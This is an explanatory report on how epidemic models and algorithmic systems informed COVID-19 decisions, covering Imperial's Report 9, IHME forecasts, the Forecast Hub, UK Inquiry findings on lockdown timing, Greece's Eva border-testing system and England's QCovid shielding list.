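The most influential model of the pandemic was a simulator that Imperial College London had built years earlier to plan for influenza. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted it to COVID-19 in *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020. The agent-based simulator places individual people in households, schools and workplaces according to census data. About a third of simulated transmission happens at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

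Ferguson and colleagues assumed a reproduction number of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and 4.4% would need hospital treatment. They also assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care and, based on clinicians' opinion, that half of those in critical care would die.

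With no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, the simulator projected that 81% of the population would be infected and that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. A rough calculation gives a similar total for Britain. If 81% of 65 million people are infected, there are about 53 million infections, and a fatality rate of 0.9% gives about 475,000 deaths. The result depends heavily on that rate, which had a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. With everything else unchanged, the British total would range from about 230,000 to 790,000 across that interval.

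The report then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves the reproduction number above 1, so immunity builds up as people catch the disease. Suppression brings the number below 1 and keeps infections low until a vaccine arrives. The table gives the British results for a reproduction number of 2.4. British hospitals could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in a surge. The last three rows show ranges because the trigger for starting general distancing (and closing schools, where the plan includes it) varied from 60 to 400 new intensive care cases a week.

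| Strategy | Deaths | Peak critical care beds | Time under general distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 | None |
| Mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity | None |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 | 68 to 87% |
| Suppression: case isolation, distancing for everyone, schools and universities closed | 12,000 to 53,000 | 1,200 to 5,700 | 81 to 89% |
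| Suppression: all of these measures for the general population | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 | 71 to 78% |

In the last row, waiting for 400 weekly cases instead of 60 more than quadruples deaths but reduces the share of time under distancing only from 78% to 71%.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either suppression or mitigation. Mitigation was unviable only by the standard that hospitals must not be overwhelmed. Many people would accept that standard, but it is still a policy objective. The researchers acknowledged that suppression would cause enormous social and economic harm and might have to last 18 months or more. Their tables present scenarios, but they recommended a policy without weighing that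 harm against the deaths it could prevent.

The report helped to move the British government from slowing the epidemic towards suppressing it, but its influence began before publication. Britain introduced advisory restrictions on the day the report was published. According to evidence put to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson had already emailed a paper on the timing of measures to an adviser in the prime minister's office on 10 March, because he was keen for the prime minister to see it. The page for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* on the government's website likewise describes the modelling as having informed policy in the preceding weeks.

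### Was the 510,000 wrong?

The figure of 510,000 deaths described what would happen in Britain if nobody did anything in response to the virus, a case that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely when they introduced it. Some critics later compared the figure with Britain's actual death toll and concluded that the model had failed. But governments and the public did a great deal, and a lower death toll under those different conditions cannot refute the scenario.

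However, the actual death toll cannot confirm the scenario either. The gap between 510,000 and the actual toll does not measure the lives saved by government orders, because many people would have stayed home without them. Report 9 described spontaneous changes in behaviour as highly likely, but its baseline left them out. An official deciding whether to impose a lockdown needs to compare it with what would happen if a frightened population received no orders, which the report did not simulate. A program trained in a simulator where people never react to danger would likewise overestimate the benefit of any order it considered.

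The scenarios with measures are easier to check because Britain adopted similar measures. Other researchers checked them while testing the simulator's code, CovidSim, with some help from the Imperial team. Their main question was how much the results could vary because of uncertainty about the inputs.

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which play no role in simulating COVID-19. The researchers used expert advice to select 60 that might matter, and exploratory runs narrowed these to 19. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values, then ran the simulator 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios from Report 9. In the stricter scenario, the inputs varied by about 20% of their average value and predicted deaths varied by about 61% of theirs, so the code roughly tripled the uncertainty. In the looser scenario, the code doubled it. Three inputs accounted for between half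 and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: how long people take to become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how quickly people with symptoms isolate.

Report 9 had estimated 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was around twice that, and a small share of runs reached five or six times as many. Britain's actual deaths were higher than the runs could account for, mainly because the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. The looser scenario came closer but was also too low. The part of the report that could be checked against events was therefore too optimistic, which may surprise readers who remember it as alarmist. However, Ferguson and colleagues had not claimed to predict the number of deaths in the following months, and the government's measures did not match either scenario exactly.

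This magnification comes partly from how the disease spreads. Infections multiply by about 49 in four weeks if they double every five days, and by 128 if they double every four. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which he said was within the range Report 9 had explored. By 25 March, SPI-M-O (2020), the government's modelling group, had adopted a doubling time of 3.3 days and a reproduction number of 2.8 as its reasonable worst case. At that rate, infections multiply by about 360 in four weeks.

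The problem would have remained even if the models had fit the data better. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous given the current state* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) found that several sets of assumptions all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions, but very different estimates of how many people were infected or immune. A planner deciding when to lift restrictions needs to know how many people are immune. Being able to reproduce a model's results doesn't help much either. Imperial has published files that regenerate its report's tables, along with an outside certificate of reproducibility (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, *CovidSim Report 9*). This rules out some kinds of programming mistake but leaves every assumption as uncertain as before.

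### A curve without an epidemic

American officials paid close attention to a model of a very different type. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for each US state in March 2020. Its first model was purely statistical and had no infected or susceptible people in it. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each state's cumulative deaths:

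deaths by day t = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final number of deaths, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α determines how sharp the peak is. The error function, erf, is a standard curve that climbs from −1 to 1. Most states had recorded few deaths when the forecasts began, so the modelers took the shape of the curve from places where the epidemic was further along, such as Wuhan.

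The formula makes daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose. That assumption was wrong in much of the United States, where deaths declined slowly after the first peak. If deaths fall half as fast as they rise, twice as many people die in the second half of the wave as in the first, and the true total is 50% higher than a symmetrical curve implies. The formula also guarantees that the epidemic ends, and it cannot represent a second wave or the effect of a state lifting its restrictions early.

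A 95% prediction interval should contain the actual outcome about 19 times out of 20. Statisticians who checked the early IHME forecasts against the next day's deaths found that on some days the outcome fell outside the interval in most states. The institute widened its intervals in later versions, and in May 2020 it switched to a hybrid model with an SEIR component. The later intervals contained more of the outcomes, largely because they were wider. But a range that covers both a quiet month and a disaster is little help to a hospital deciding how many ventilators to order.

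The early IHME model resembles the pattern-learning neural network that did well in familiar conditions and badly under a new lockdown. Both extrapolate patterns in past data, so there is no reason to expect either to be accurate when the conditions that produced those patterns change.

### What pooling forecasts could and could not do

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub reduced dependence on any single model. Each week, dozens of teams submitted predictions for the following weeks, using SEIR models, statistical methods or machine learning. Each prediction was a set of quantiles, such as the number that deaths had a 2.5% chance of falling below and the number they had a 2.5% chance of exceeding. For most of the pandemic, the Hub combined the forecasts by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile, which limited the influence of any one extreme submission.

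Scoring such forecasts requires a rule that rewards both accuracy and an honest statement of uncertainty. The Hub's score builds on this formula, in which lower is better:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the interval

α is the share of outcomes that the interval is supposed to miss. For a 95% interval it is 0.05, so each death outside the interval costs 40 points. Suppose one team predicts between 900 and 1,100 deaths and another predicts between 600 and 1,600. If 1,050 people die, the first team scores 200 and the second 1,000. If 1,400 die, the second team still scores 1,000 but the first scores 12,200. The narrow forecast is the better bet only if it misses that badly less than about 7% of the time. The full measure, called the weighted interval score, averages over several intervals and adds the error of the median.

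The combined forecast of deaths was more consistently accurate than the individual models, whose performance varied a lot between places and periods. Its errors were larger for dates further ahead. Deaths are relatively easy to predict a week or two in advance because most of the people who will die in that time are already ill, and many already appear in the case counts.

Reported cases have no such early signal. Forecasts of cases were least reliable when cases were changing fast, including the start of the Delta and Omicron waves, which was also when officials most needed a warning. In those weeks, the actual count fell outside the 95% intervals far more than 5% of the time. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) gives one reason why turning points are hard to predict. In its model, a relatively small change in how people respond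 to the epidemic delayed the peak by up to 50%. New variants and incomplete reporting add to the difficulty.

Pooling forecasts does not help much at turning points, and taking the median can make the forecast worse. If four teams extend a rising trend to 1,200 cases and a fifth correctly expects a fall to 600, the median is 1,200. The median protects the combined forecast from bad outliers, but it also discards the correct forecast when only one team predicts the turn. Newer AI forecasters need to be tested at turning points. The Google system's test covered only three forecast dates, too few to show how it would perform at the start of a wave.

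### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, British modellers published scenarios for the new Omicron variant. At the upper end, the scenarios with no further restrictions showed thousands of people dying each day at the peak. Ministers decided against another lockdown in England, and deaths stayed far below that level. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* reports more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 across the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, an average of roughly 125 a day, although the peak was higher.

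The defence of Report 9's unmitigated scenario works less well here. England did not impose the restrictions that the scenarios left out, so their stated condition roughly held. People became more cautious on their own, but outcomes differed from the worst scenarios mainly because Omicron was much milder than those scenarios assumed. Early evidence from South Africa had suggested this, but in December nobody could be sure that it would hold for England's older population, which had a different history of infection and vaccination.

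The dispute that followed was about which scenarios the modellers chose to show. Critics argued that officials had asked mainly for cases in which the government would have to act, and that modellers supplied these and neglected milder ones. Defenders replied that hospitals have to plan for bad outcomes, and that modellers who answer officials' questions are doing their job. Planning for the bad case was established practice. When SPI-M-O chose its worst case in March 2020, it used Imperial's figures rather than those of a group at Warwick because Imperial's assumptions were more pessimistic.

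Both sides have a point, but the critics' point matters more for choosing a policy. A worst case is useful for deciding how many beds to prepare, but not for deciding whether to close schools, because that choice depends on how likely the worst case is, and scenarios usually come without probabilities. In the earlier example of the uncertain outbreak, the probability needed to justify moderate measures was 4% or 88%, depending on the value placed on a death. An official who sees only severe scenarios cannot tell whether the probability is above or below either threshold. An AI planner that compares actions only in severe scenarios also fails to account for how likely they are, and will recommend restrictions too often.

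*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that Britain's official statistics tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response. Yet the decision on Omicron was also a gamble. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. The good outcome and the missed upper range are not enough to judge how well the ministers or the modellers reasoned.

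### When waiting was the harmful advice

Stricter advice would probably have done more harm than good during the Omicron wave, but it would probably have helped in Britain's first wave. In November 2025, the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decision-making during the pandemic, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). The inquiry described the response of the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late".

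The UK government's first plan was to slow the spread without stopping it. By 13 March 2020, it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated and that the plan risked overwhelming hospitals. Limited testing had hidden the spread. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry found that the earlier attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was circulating.

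The plan also required more control over the epidemic than anyone had. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Morris and colleagues' optimal plan also delays restrictions on purpose, and it is fragile for the same reason.

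Hallett judged the scientific advice to be of high quality. Much of it came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times and drew on more than 350 scientists. The weaknesses were in how the groups of scientists worked together. A co-chair of SPI-M-O described its links with the government's behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially", although public behaviour was among the largest unknowns in the models. Ferguson complained that requiring several independent groups to agree had slowed things down. Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality ratio on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not report one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Waiting for agreement protects officials from one team's mistake, but an epidemic that doubles every few days can double several times during the wait.

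The Inquiry also found that SAGE's advice was less useful because the government had not clearly stated its objectives. Human advisers can work around this by setting out options. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that SAGE should do so because weighing the options is the job of elected politicians, and that the slogan "following the science" hides the difference between giving advice and making the decision. An AI planner needs an objective before it can rank options. If ministers have not stated one, the developers will have to choose it.

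### How many lives would an earlier lockdown have saved?

The Inquiry stated in its summary that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. This estimate, the Inquiry's most quoted number, came from a model. The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Imperial researchers.

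Critics attacked the figure at once. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson said the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible". It cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study, which found that countries locking down earlier did not have lower excess deaths.

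Simple arithmetic makes the 48% estimate less strange. With Ferguson's doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days, infections multiply by between 3.2 and 3.7 in a week. If a set of measures stops growth, introducing the whole set a week earlier would prevent roughly 70% of the infections that follow. The estimate of 48% is lower, which would make sense if people were already becoming more careful before 23 March. This arithmetic assumes that the measures stopped the growth, which UnHerd disputes. However, the average effect of 3% for lockdown orders is not directly comparable with the 48%, because studies of orders try to isolate what compulsion added to everything else people were doing.

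The main flaw in the Inquiry's claim was that it credited a lockdown order with the effect of a whole set of measures. The Office for Statistics Regulation examined the claim in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for starting the entire response a week sooner, not for an earlier lockdown order alone. The regulator also objected to the statement that modelling had "established" the figure, because this overstated its certainty. It did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

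The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that the word was too definitive. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he pointed out that the main report used more cautious language and that the underlying paper had not made the treatment of voluntary measures clear. He also said that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. That is a reasonable defence of the finding, though not of the number. The 800-page report contained the right caveats, but the summary that most people read left them out. A system that condenses model results for ministers could easily omit such caveats in the same way.

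The case against delay does not depend on the 23,000 figure. The Inquiry also concluded that if restrictions had begun sooner, when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. If so, waiting was worse for both lives and liberty, which people usually treat as competing goals. This conclusion is also about events that did not happen, but it agrees with Report 9's tables, in which starting late led to many more deaths and only slightly less time under restrictions.

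Autumn 2020 is stronger evidence, because by then governments had better data and a previous wave to learn from. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided the national one that began on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and its cases grew more gradually. The four nations differ too much for a clean comparison, but none of these delays was due to a missing forecast.

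A system that reconsiders restrictions every ten days makes a recommendation each time, even when the output is "no change". Report 9 put the lag between a measure and its effect on hospital numbers at two to three weeks. During that lag, a system that relies on hospital data can recommend no change twice while infections multiply many times over. Advice to wait rarely looks extreme, so an agency that sends only drastic recommendations for human review would miss both.

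## How did the algorithms that made COVID-19 decisions perform?

Researchers have published very little evidence on whether AI improved officials' decisions during COVID-19. For *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (2026), Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues searched three databases for studies of AI that supported decisions by elected leaders or appointed health officials. They covered 2014 to 2024 to include both the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19. The search returned 13,239 records. After removing duplicates and screening abstracts, they read 73 papers in full and kept seven.

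All seven are about COVID-19. None measured whether AI led to better health or better decisions, and none compared AI with the methods officials would otherwise have used. Most simply describe a tool:

| Country | What the software did | Decisions it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Screened vaccine research for relevant papers | National guidance on doses and boosters |
| Chile | Ran machine-learning models behind a dashboard | Infection control, hospital resources, vaccination |
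| China (two studies) | Collected and analysed data on cases, contacts and travel | Transport closures, contact tracing, return to work |
| India | Tracked symptoms and movement through an app and heat maps | Contact tracing, public communication |
| Malaysia | Predicted case numbers from past cases and deaths | Movement restrictions in populous states |
| Saudi Arabia | Issued travel permits, monitored quarantine and sent exposure alerts | Quarantine and other preventive measures |

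These tools differed greatly in how close they came to making a decision. The Canadian software sorted papers to help experts find the useful ones, and the experts then wrote the guidance. Campbell and colleagues distinguish such analytical tools, whose output people have to interpret, from decision support systems, which recommend a specific action. In three of the seven studies, they found little documentation of how the output affected policy. The Saudi study reports a more direct link but does not specify which policies the app informed.

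The review probably misses much real-world use, because it excluded conference papers and anything not in English, and governments often deploy software without publishing a study of it. It also leaves out two of the best-documented cases, Greece's border-testing system, Eva, and an English system that selected which people were advised to stay at home. Unlike most of the tools in the table, both systems produced output that determined what happened to particular people. Eva's designers did compare it with alternatives.

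### Greece: choosing whom to test at the border

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to reopen to tourists but could not test them all. Neither the European Union nor Greece's scientific committee had approved rapid tests, and new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive. The government planned to test travellers at random. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues worked with the government to build Eva, a system that chose whom to test instead. Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020. In August and September, it allocated about 5,400 tests a day, enough for roughly one in six arriving travellers.

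Each household completed a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving each member's origin, age group, gender and destination within Greece. Eva grouped travellers into types, such as everyone arriving from Madrid, and used test results from the previous two weeks to estimate how many people of each type were infected. At the start of each day, it set how many travellers of each type to test at each port of entry. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

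Eva uses a form of reinforcement learning called a multi-armed bandit, named after the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Eva learned from real travellers' test results, so it didn't need a model of how the virus spreads, unlike the programs trained in simulated epidemics.

### Estimating risk from very few positive tests

The obvious way to estimate the infection rate among travellers from a country was to take the share of their recent tests that were positive. This estimate was almost useless because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected and some countries sent few people. Its typical error was about 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical infection rate, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate.

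Eva therefore moved each type's estimate towards the average for all types, by an amount that depended on how many people it had tested:

estimate = (S × average rate + n × observed rate) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests for that type, and S sets how much weight the average gets. The designers calculated S from the data. Suppose, for illustration, that the average rate is 0.2% and S is 300. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the observed rate is 2%, but the estimate is 0.46%. If 100 of 5,000 travellers from a large country test positive, the observed rate is also 2%, and the estimate is 1.9%. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

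The designers also tried gradient boosting, a more flexible machine-learning method that is often very accurate on data of this kind. To see how stable it was, they added one invented positive test, for a traveller from one country, to 67,154 real records and trained the model again. The estimated infection rate fell by 81% for one unrelated country and rose by 504% for another. The first country's rate had been above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss changing its travel rules, but with the added test the country would have looked safe.

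Bastani and colleagues rejected the method because of this instability and because nobody could explain the changes to the epidemiologists who checked the estimates every day. They wanted a method in which an extra positive test never lowers anyone's estimated risk. They prove that their own method has this property when the number of types is very large, so the guarantee is weaker for a system with a few hundred types. But the formula is simple enough for an official to see why an estimate changed.

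Eva's designers kept the number of traveller types small for the same reason. Combining every age group, gender and region of origin would have produced more than 500,000 types. Eva started with countries and split one only when test results showed a clear difference within it. For instance, it could separate Madrid from the rest of Spain. It never created a type based on age or gender all summer, so where travellers came from determined how likely Eva was to test them.

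### Spending tests on uncertainty

Eva also tested some types because it had little data on them. If it had given every test to the types with the highest estimated risk, it would soon have had no recent results for the others, and an outbreak in a country that had looked fairly safe could have gone unnoticed.

Suppose that 10 of 5,000 travellers from one country test positive. The true infection rate is probably between 0.1% and 0.4%. If none of 50 travellers from another country test positive, the true rate could still be nearly 6% on that evidence alone. Testing a few more travellers from the second country is useful beyond the infections it is expected to find, because it might reveal a high infection rate. Eva gave each type of traveller a score that increased with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and allocated tests by score.

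The laboratory delay made this harder because a traveller type stays uncertain until its results come back. An ordinary algorithm would keep assigning tests to that type for up to two days, possibly thousands of them. Eva's designers solved this by reducing a type's uncertainty as soon as the system assigned it a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. When they recalculated the allocation for 1 September 2020 without this adjustment, far too many tests went to travellers from low-risk countries.

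Some Greek officials initially regarded tests on apparently low-risk travellers as a waste. The system's designers showed them a chart with a range around the estimated risk for each type of traveller, and pointed out that a type with a wide range might be riskier than estimated. The chart became part of the officials' daily dashboard.

### How much better than random?

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October, when there were fewer travellers, it found an estimated 1.36 times as many.

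Random testing is a low standard, though. Greece could also have tested travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases per person, deaths per person or share of positive tests, as recent European proposals suggested. Eva found between 25% and 45% more infected travellers than these rules would have in the peak season, and between 9% and 14% more afterwards. The rules need the same forms and laboratories as Eva, so the difference is what Eva gained by learning from its own results. Greece could have achieved the rest of Eva's advantage over random testing, roughly half, by applying a simple formula to public statistics.

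Even with Eva in use, about two-thirds of infected travellers without symptoms entered Greece undetected, assuming every test was accurate. Random tests on 16.7% of arrivals would find about 16.7% of the infected ones, and Eva found 1.85 times as many, or about 31%. USC Marshall's *A Data Driven Reopening*, a page from the business school where two of Eva's designers worked, acknowledges that no screening can find everyone and describes Greece's contact tracing as the way to catch the rest.

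The 1.85 figure is an estimate, because Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva. It is still more trustworthy than the gains that other researchers calculated by running their program's advice through their own epidemic model. Eva tested at least a few travellers from across the range of types, including those with low estimated risk, so its records contain direct evidence of how many infections a different allocation would have found. However, Eva's designers evaluated it themselves, and they counted infections found at the border. The number of cases this prevented inside Greece also depends on how many people each infected traveller would have infected and whether those who tested positive isolated.

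### Why the problem suited an algorithm

Eva's goal was narrow and close to what officials wanted, which left little room for reward hacking. Each decision also had a clear result within two days, whereas the effect of a school closure takes weeks to appear and is hard to separate from that of other measures.

Eva's mistakes also did little harm. A healthy traveller whom Eva selected had to take a swab test, and most of those tested could carry on with their holiday within 24 hours. If Eva overestimated the risk from one country, the negative results lowered the estimate within days.

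Some decisions around Eva did require a trade-off between health and money. Its designers had to arrange for 32 laboratories to process samples from the 40 ports of entry, many on remote islands. More transport routes would let the system find more infections but would cost more. Officials were reluctant or unable to say how many euros finding an extra infection was worth, so the designers built a tool that showed them the options instead of fixing a weight. In one comparison, a network with 31 routes found almost as many infections as one with 43. The officials could then use their own knowledge of the ports to choose a network, much as they would choose from a Pareto front.

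Officials also used Eva's estimates as one input to decisions they made themselves, such as where to send mobile testing units and which countries should face stricter travel rules. These decisions had higher stakes and slower feedback, and the testing algorithm's success doesn't show whether they were good. Errors in choosing whom to test were corrected using the next results, but a mistaken travel rule could damage relations with another country long before anyone noticed the mistake.

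### England: scoring patients for the shielding list

During the pandemic, England kept a Shielded Patient List of people it considered "clinically extremely vulnerable". The government advised them to shield, which in early 2021 meant staying at home except for exercise and medical appointments. The National Health Service (NHS) originally added people to the list if they had one of a set of medical conditions, such as severe respiratory disease or an organ transplant. This missed people who had none of these conditions but had several moderate risks that added up to a high one.

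England's chief medical officer commissioned a model to find them. QCovid, which researchers led by the University of Oxford developed from data on the first wave, combines age, sex, ethnicity, weight, local deprivation and medical history. It estimates a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and then dying or needing hospital treatment. A transparency record by the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital (2022) identifies it as a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method in medicine. In simplified form:

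risk = baseline risk × multiplier for factor 1 × multiplier for factor 2 × …

Patient data determine the multipliers. Someone with three factors that each double the risk has eight times the baseline risk, even if none of the three alone would have put them on the original list. Once fitted, QCovid was a fixed formula and, unlike Eva, did not learn from the results of its decisions.

In February 2021, NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, ran the model on centrally held records. According to BBC News' *Covid*, it was expected to add 1.7 million people to the 2.3 million already on the shielding list, although a later count was 1.5 million. About 900,000 of those being added were over 70 and had already been offered a vaccine, and family doctors (GPs) had to prioritise most of the others. The expected increase was proportionally much larger in some poor areas. The London borough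 of Brent had 17,000 people shielding and expected another 24,000, which a councillor there took as stark evidence of its health inequalities.

### Where to draw the line

QCovid estimated each person's risk of catching and dying of COVID-19, but people had to decide what counted as high risk. In the Oxford research, most of the people who died of COVID-19 would have been in about the top 2% of the population by estimated risk. According to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, the chief medical officer and senior clinicians used this finding to set two thresholds, an absolute risk of 0.5% and a relative risk of 10 (ten times that of a person of the same age and sex with no other risk factors).

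Relative risk can pick out younger people whose absolute risk is small. If a healthy woman of 30 had a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying of COVID-19, another woman of that age with ten times the risk would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, a fiftieth of the 0.5% absolute threshold. Even someone exactly at that threshold had a 99.5% chance of not dying of COVID-19 over the period the model covered.

A low threshold is reasonable for deciding who gets a vaccine first, because including someone unnecessarily mainly means a slightly longer wait for somebody else. It is harder to justify for advising someone to stay at home for weeks. England used the same list for both. In a letter to hospital doctors, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), NHS England wrote that adding people to the list was "the easiest way to ensure earlier vaccination" and accepted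 that many might not find the shielding advice relevant, since infections were falling. Jenny Harries, the deputy chief medical officer, described the approach as "risk averse".

The arrangement had practical advantages. The list already existed, and being on it gave people access to sick pay, priority for online food shopping and help collecting medicines. There was no legal penalty for ignoring the advice to shield, which was due to last only until 31 March. But a letter telling people they were at extreme risk could still harm them. A representative of the MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, said the news would be a "huge shock" to some people, who might have to change their lives drastically. Two thresholds, one for early vaccination and a higher one for shielding, would have let officials offer early vaccination widely without frightening so many people.

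### How missing data became high risk

The central records had gaps, and the model needed a value for every factor. NHS Digital filled them as follows:

| Missing information | Value used |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | 31, which is in the obese range |
| Ethnicity | The group with the highest estimated risk |
| Sex | The sex with the higher estimated risk |
| Postcode | Average deprivation for the UK |

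The defaults for missing ethnicity and sex were Black African and male, according to Pulse's guide for GPs, *Additional people are now being added to the Shielded Patient List*. NHS Digital told Pulse that it had used at least one default for approximately 430,000 patients (*Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*). It said it did this deliberately to avoid leaving out people at real risk, and acknowledged that it would overestimate the risk for some patients.

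The agency also considered it "highly unlikely" that a single default alone would put someone over the threshold. But the model multiplies risks, so a default could still put someone over it in combination with their recorded conditions. Suppose a patient's conditions give her a relative risk of 7, and the default for her missing ethnicity multiplies this by 1.5. Her score becomes 10.5, and she goes on the list. The defaults had the most effect on people near the threshold, who most needed accurate data.

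Wrong or incomplete data also caused problems. Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that develops during pregnancy and can resolve after birth. Some women who had recovered from it were still recorded as having diabetes, and others had incomplete records that triggered a default. NHS Digital later accepted that women did not need to be on the list if past gestational diabetes was their only significant condition, their BMI was between 16 and 41, and their blood sugar had since tested below the diabetic range. These women could ask to leave the list and would still get an early vaccine. Past gestational diabetes raises the chance of undiagnosed diabetes, so it was right for the model to take it into account, but a recent blood test was much better evidence of whether a woman had diabetes.

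Coding errors also meant that GPs had to review patients with Down's syndrome, which was already grounds for shielding. Kamlesh Khunti, a GP who helped to develop QCovid, had told Pulse that it offered "precision" in assessing risk. That may have been true of the formula, which the Office for National Statistics had tested on separate data and found to be excellent at ranking people by risk. But the ranking is useful only if the information about each person is right, and the central records had not been kept for this purpose.

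The government had foreseen that inaccurate, outdated or missing medical records might cause the system to misidentify people as high risk, and had listed this in its log of potential hazards. Yet the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS Digital said that suitable safeguards had prevented the documented hazards from occurring. This is hard to reconcile with the gestational diabetes cases. The statement may refer only to a later version of QCovid that doctors used with individual patients, but the record covers both uses and doesn't distinguish between them.

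### Who could overrule QCovid?

Officials designed the process to respect clinical judgement. NHS Digital did not score people whom a doctor had already removed from the list or assessed as being at low or moderate risk, so the model could not reverse those decisions. GPs and specialists could add or remove anyone at any time. They could also see which patients had scored below the threshold, some of whom might have been close enough to it to need review.

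For everyone else, the model's decision took effect before any human review. NHS England explained in its letter that NHS Digital would add patients to the list directly to act quickly, and some patients received their letters before their hospital could see that they were on it. This was defensible when each week without a vaccine could matter, but correcting a mistake then depended on a patient noticing it and a GP having time to deal with it.

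NHS Digital saved time by skipping review at the start, but this left GPs to do some of the work afterwards, and they complained. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that one repeated review had taken her practice many hours and still had not resolved every case. Simon Hodes, a GP in Watford, liked the idea of ranking patients by risk but said that another inaccurate central list had caused anxiety for patients and chaos for practices.

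Doctors could check a patient's score with a version of QCovid, but the result did not always match the central calculation, which used hospital records as well as GP records and filled gaps with default values. A GP's result might have been lower because the GP had better information about the patient, or because the GP's records lacked a hospital diagnosis that the central calculation included. A note in each patient's record helped by showing whether the central calculation had used a default, but the doctor still had to work out which result to believe.

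It is also unclear how many lives the list saved. The model's accuracy in ranking people by risk is not enough to tell, because the benefit depends on how much sooner the people added to the list were vaccinated and how many would otherwise have caught the virus in the meantime. Timing probably limited the benefit, since the researchers published the model in October 2020 but NHS England did not approve its use until 15 February 2021, when infections were already falling. QCovid's estimates of absolute risk also came from an earlier period of the pandemic, before new variants and widespread immunity, so a 0.5% threshold no longer meant quite what it had in the original research. The government later described the tool mainly as a guide to relative risk.

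### Goals, feedback and the right to object

The two systems differed less in mathematical sophistication than in the problems officials gave them:

| | Eva | QCovid in February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find infected travellers | Identify people at high risk, for both vaccination and shielding |
| Feedback | Test results in 24 to 48 hours | None built into the decision |
| Data | Forms and tests collected for the purpose | Medical records kept for other purposes |
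| Treatment of gaps | Estimate near the average, then test more people | Mostly assume higher than average risk |
| Cost of wrongly selecting someone | A swab and a short wait | Anxiety and possibly weeks at home |
| Human control | Officials monitored estimates and set travel rules | Doctors could remove people after the event |

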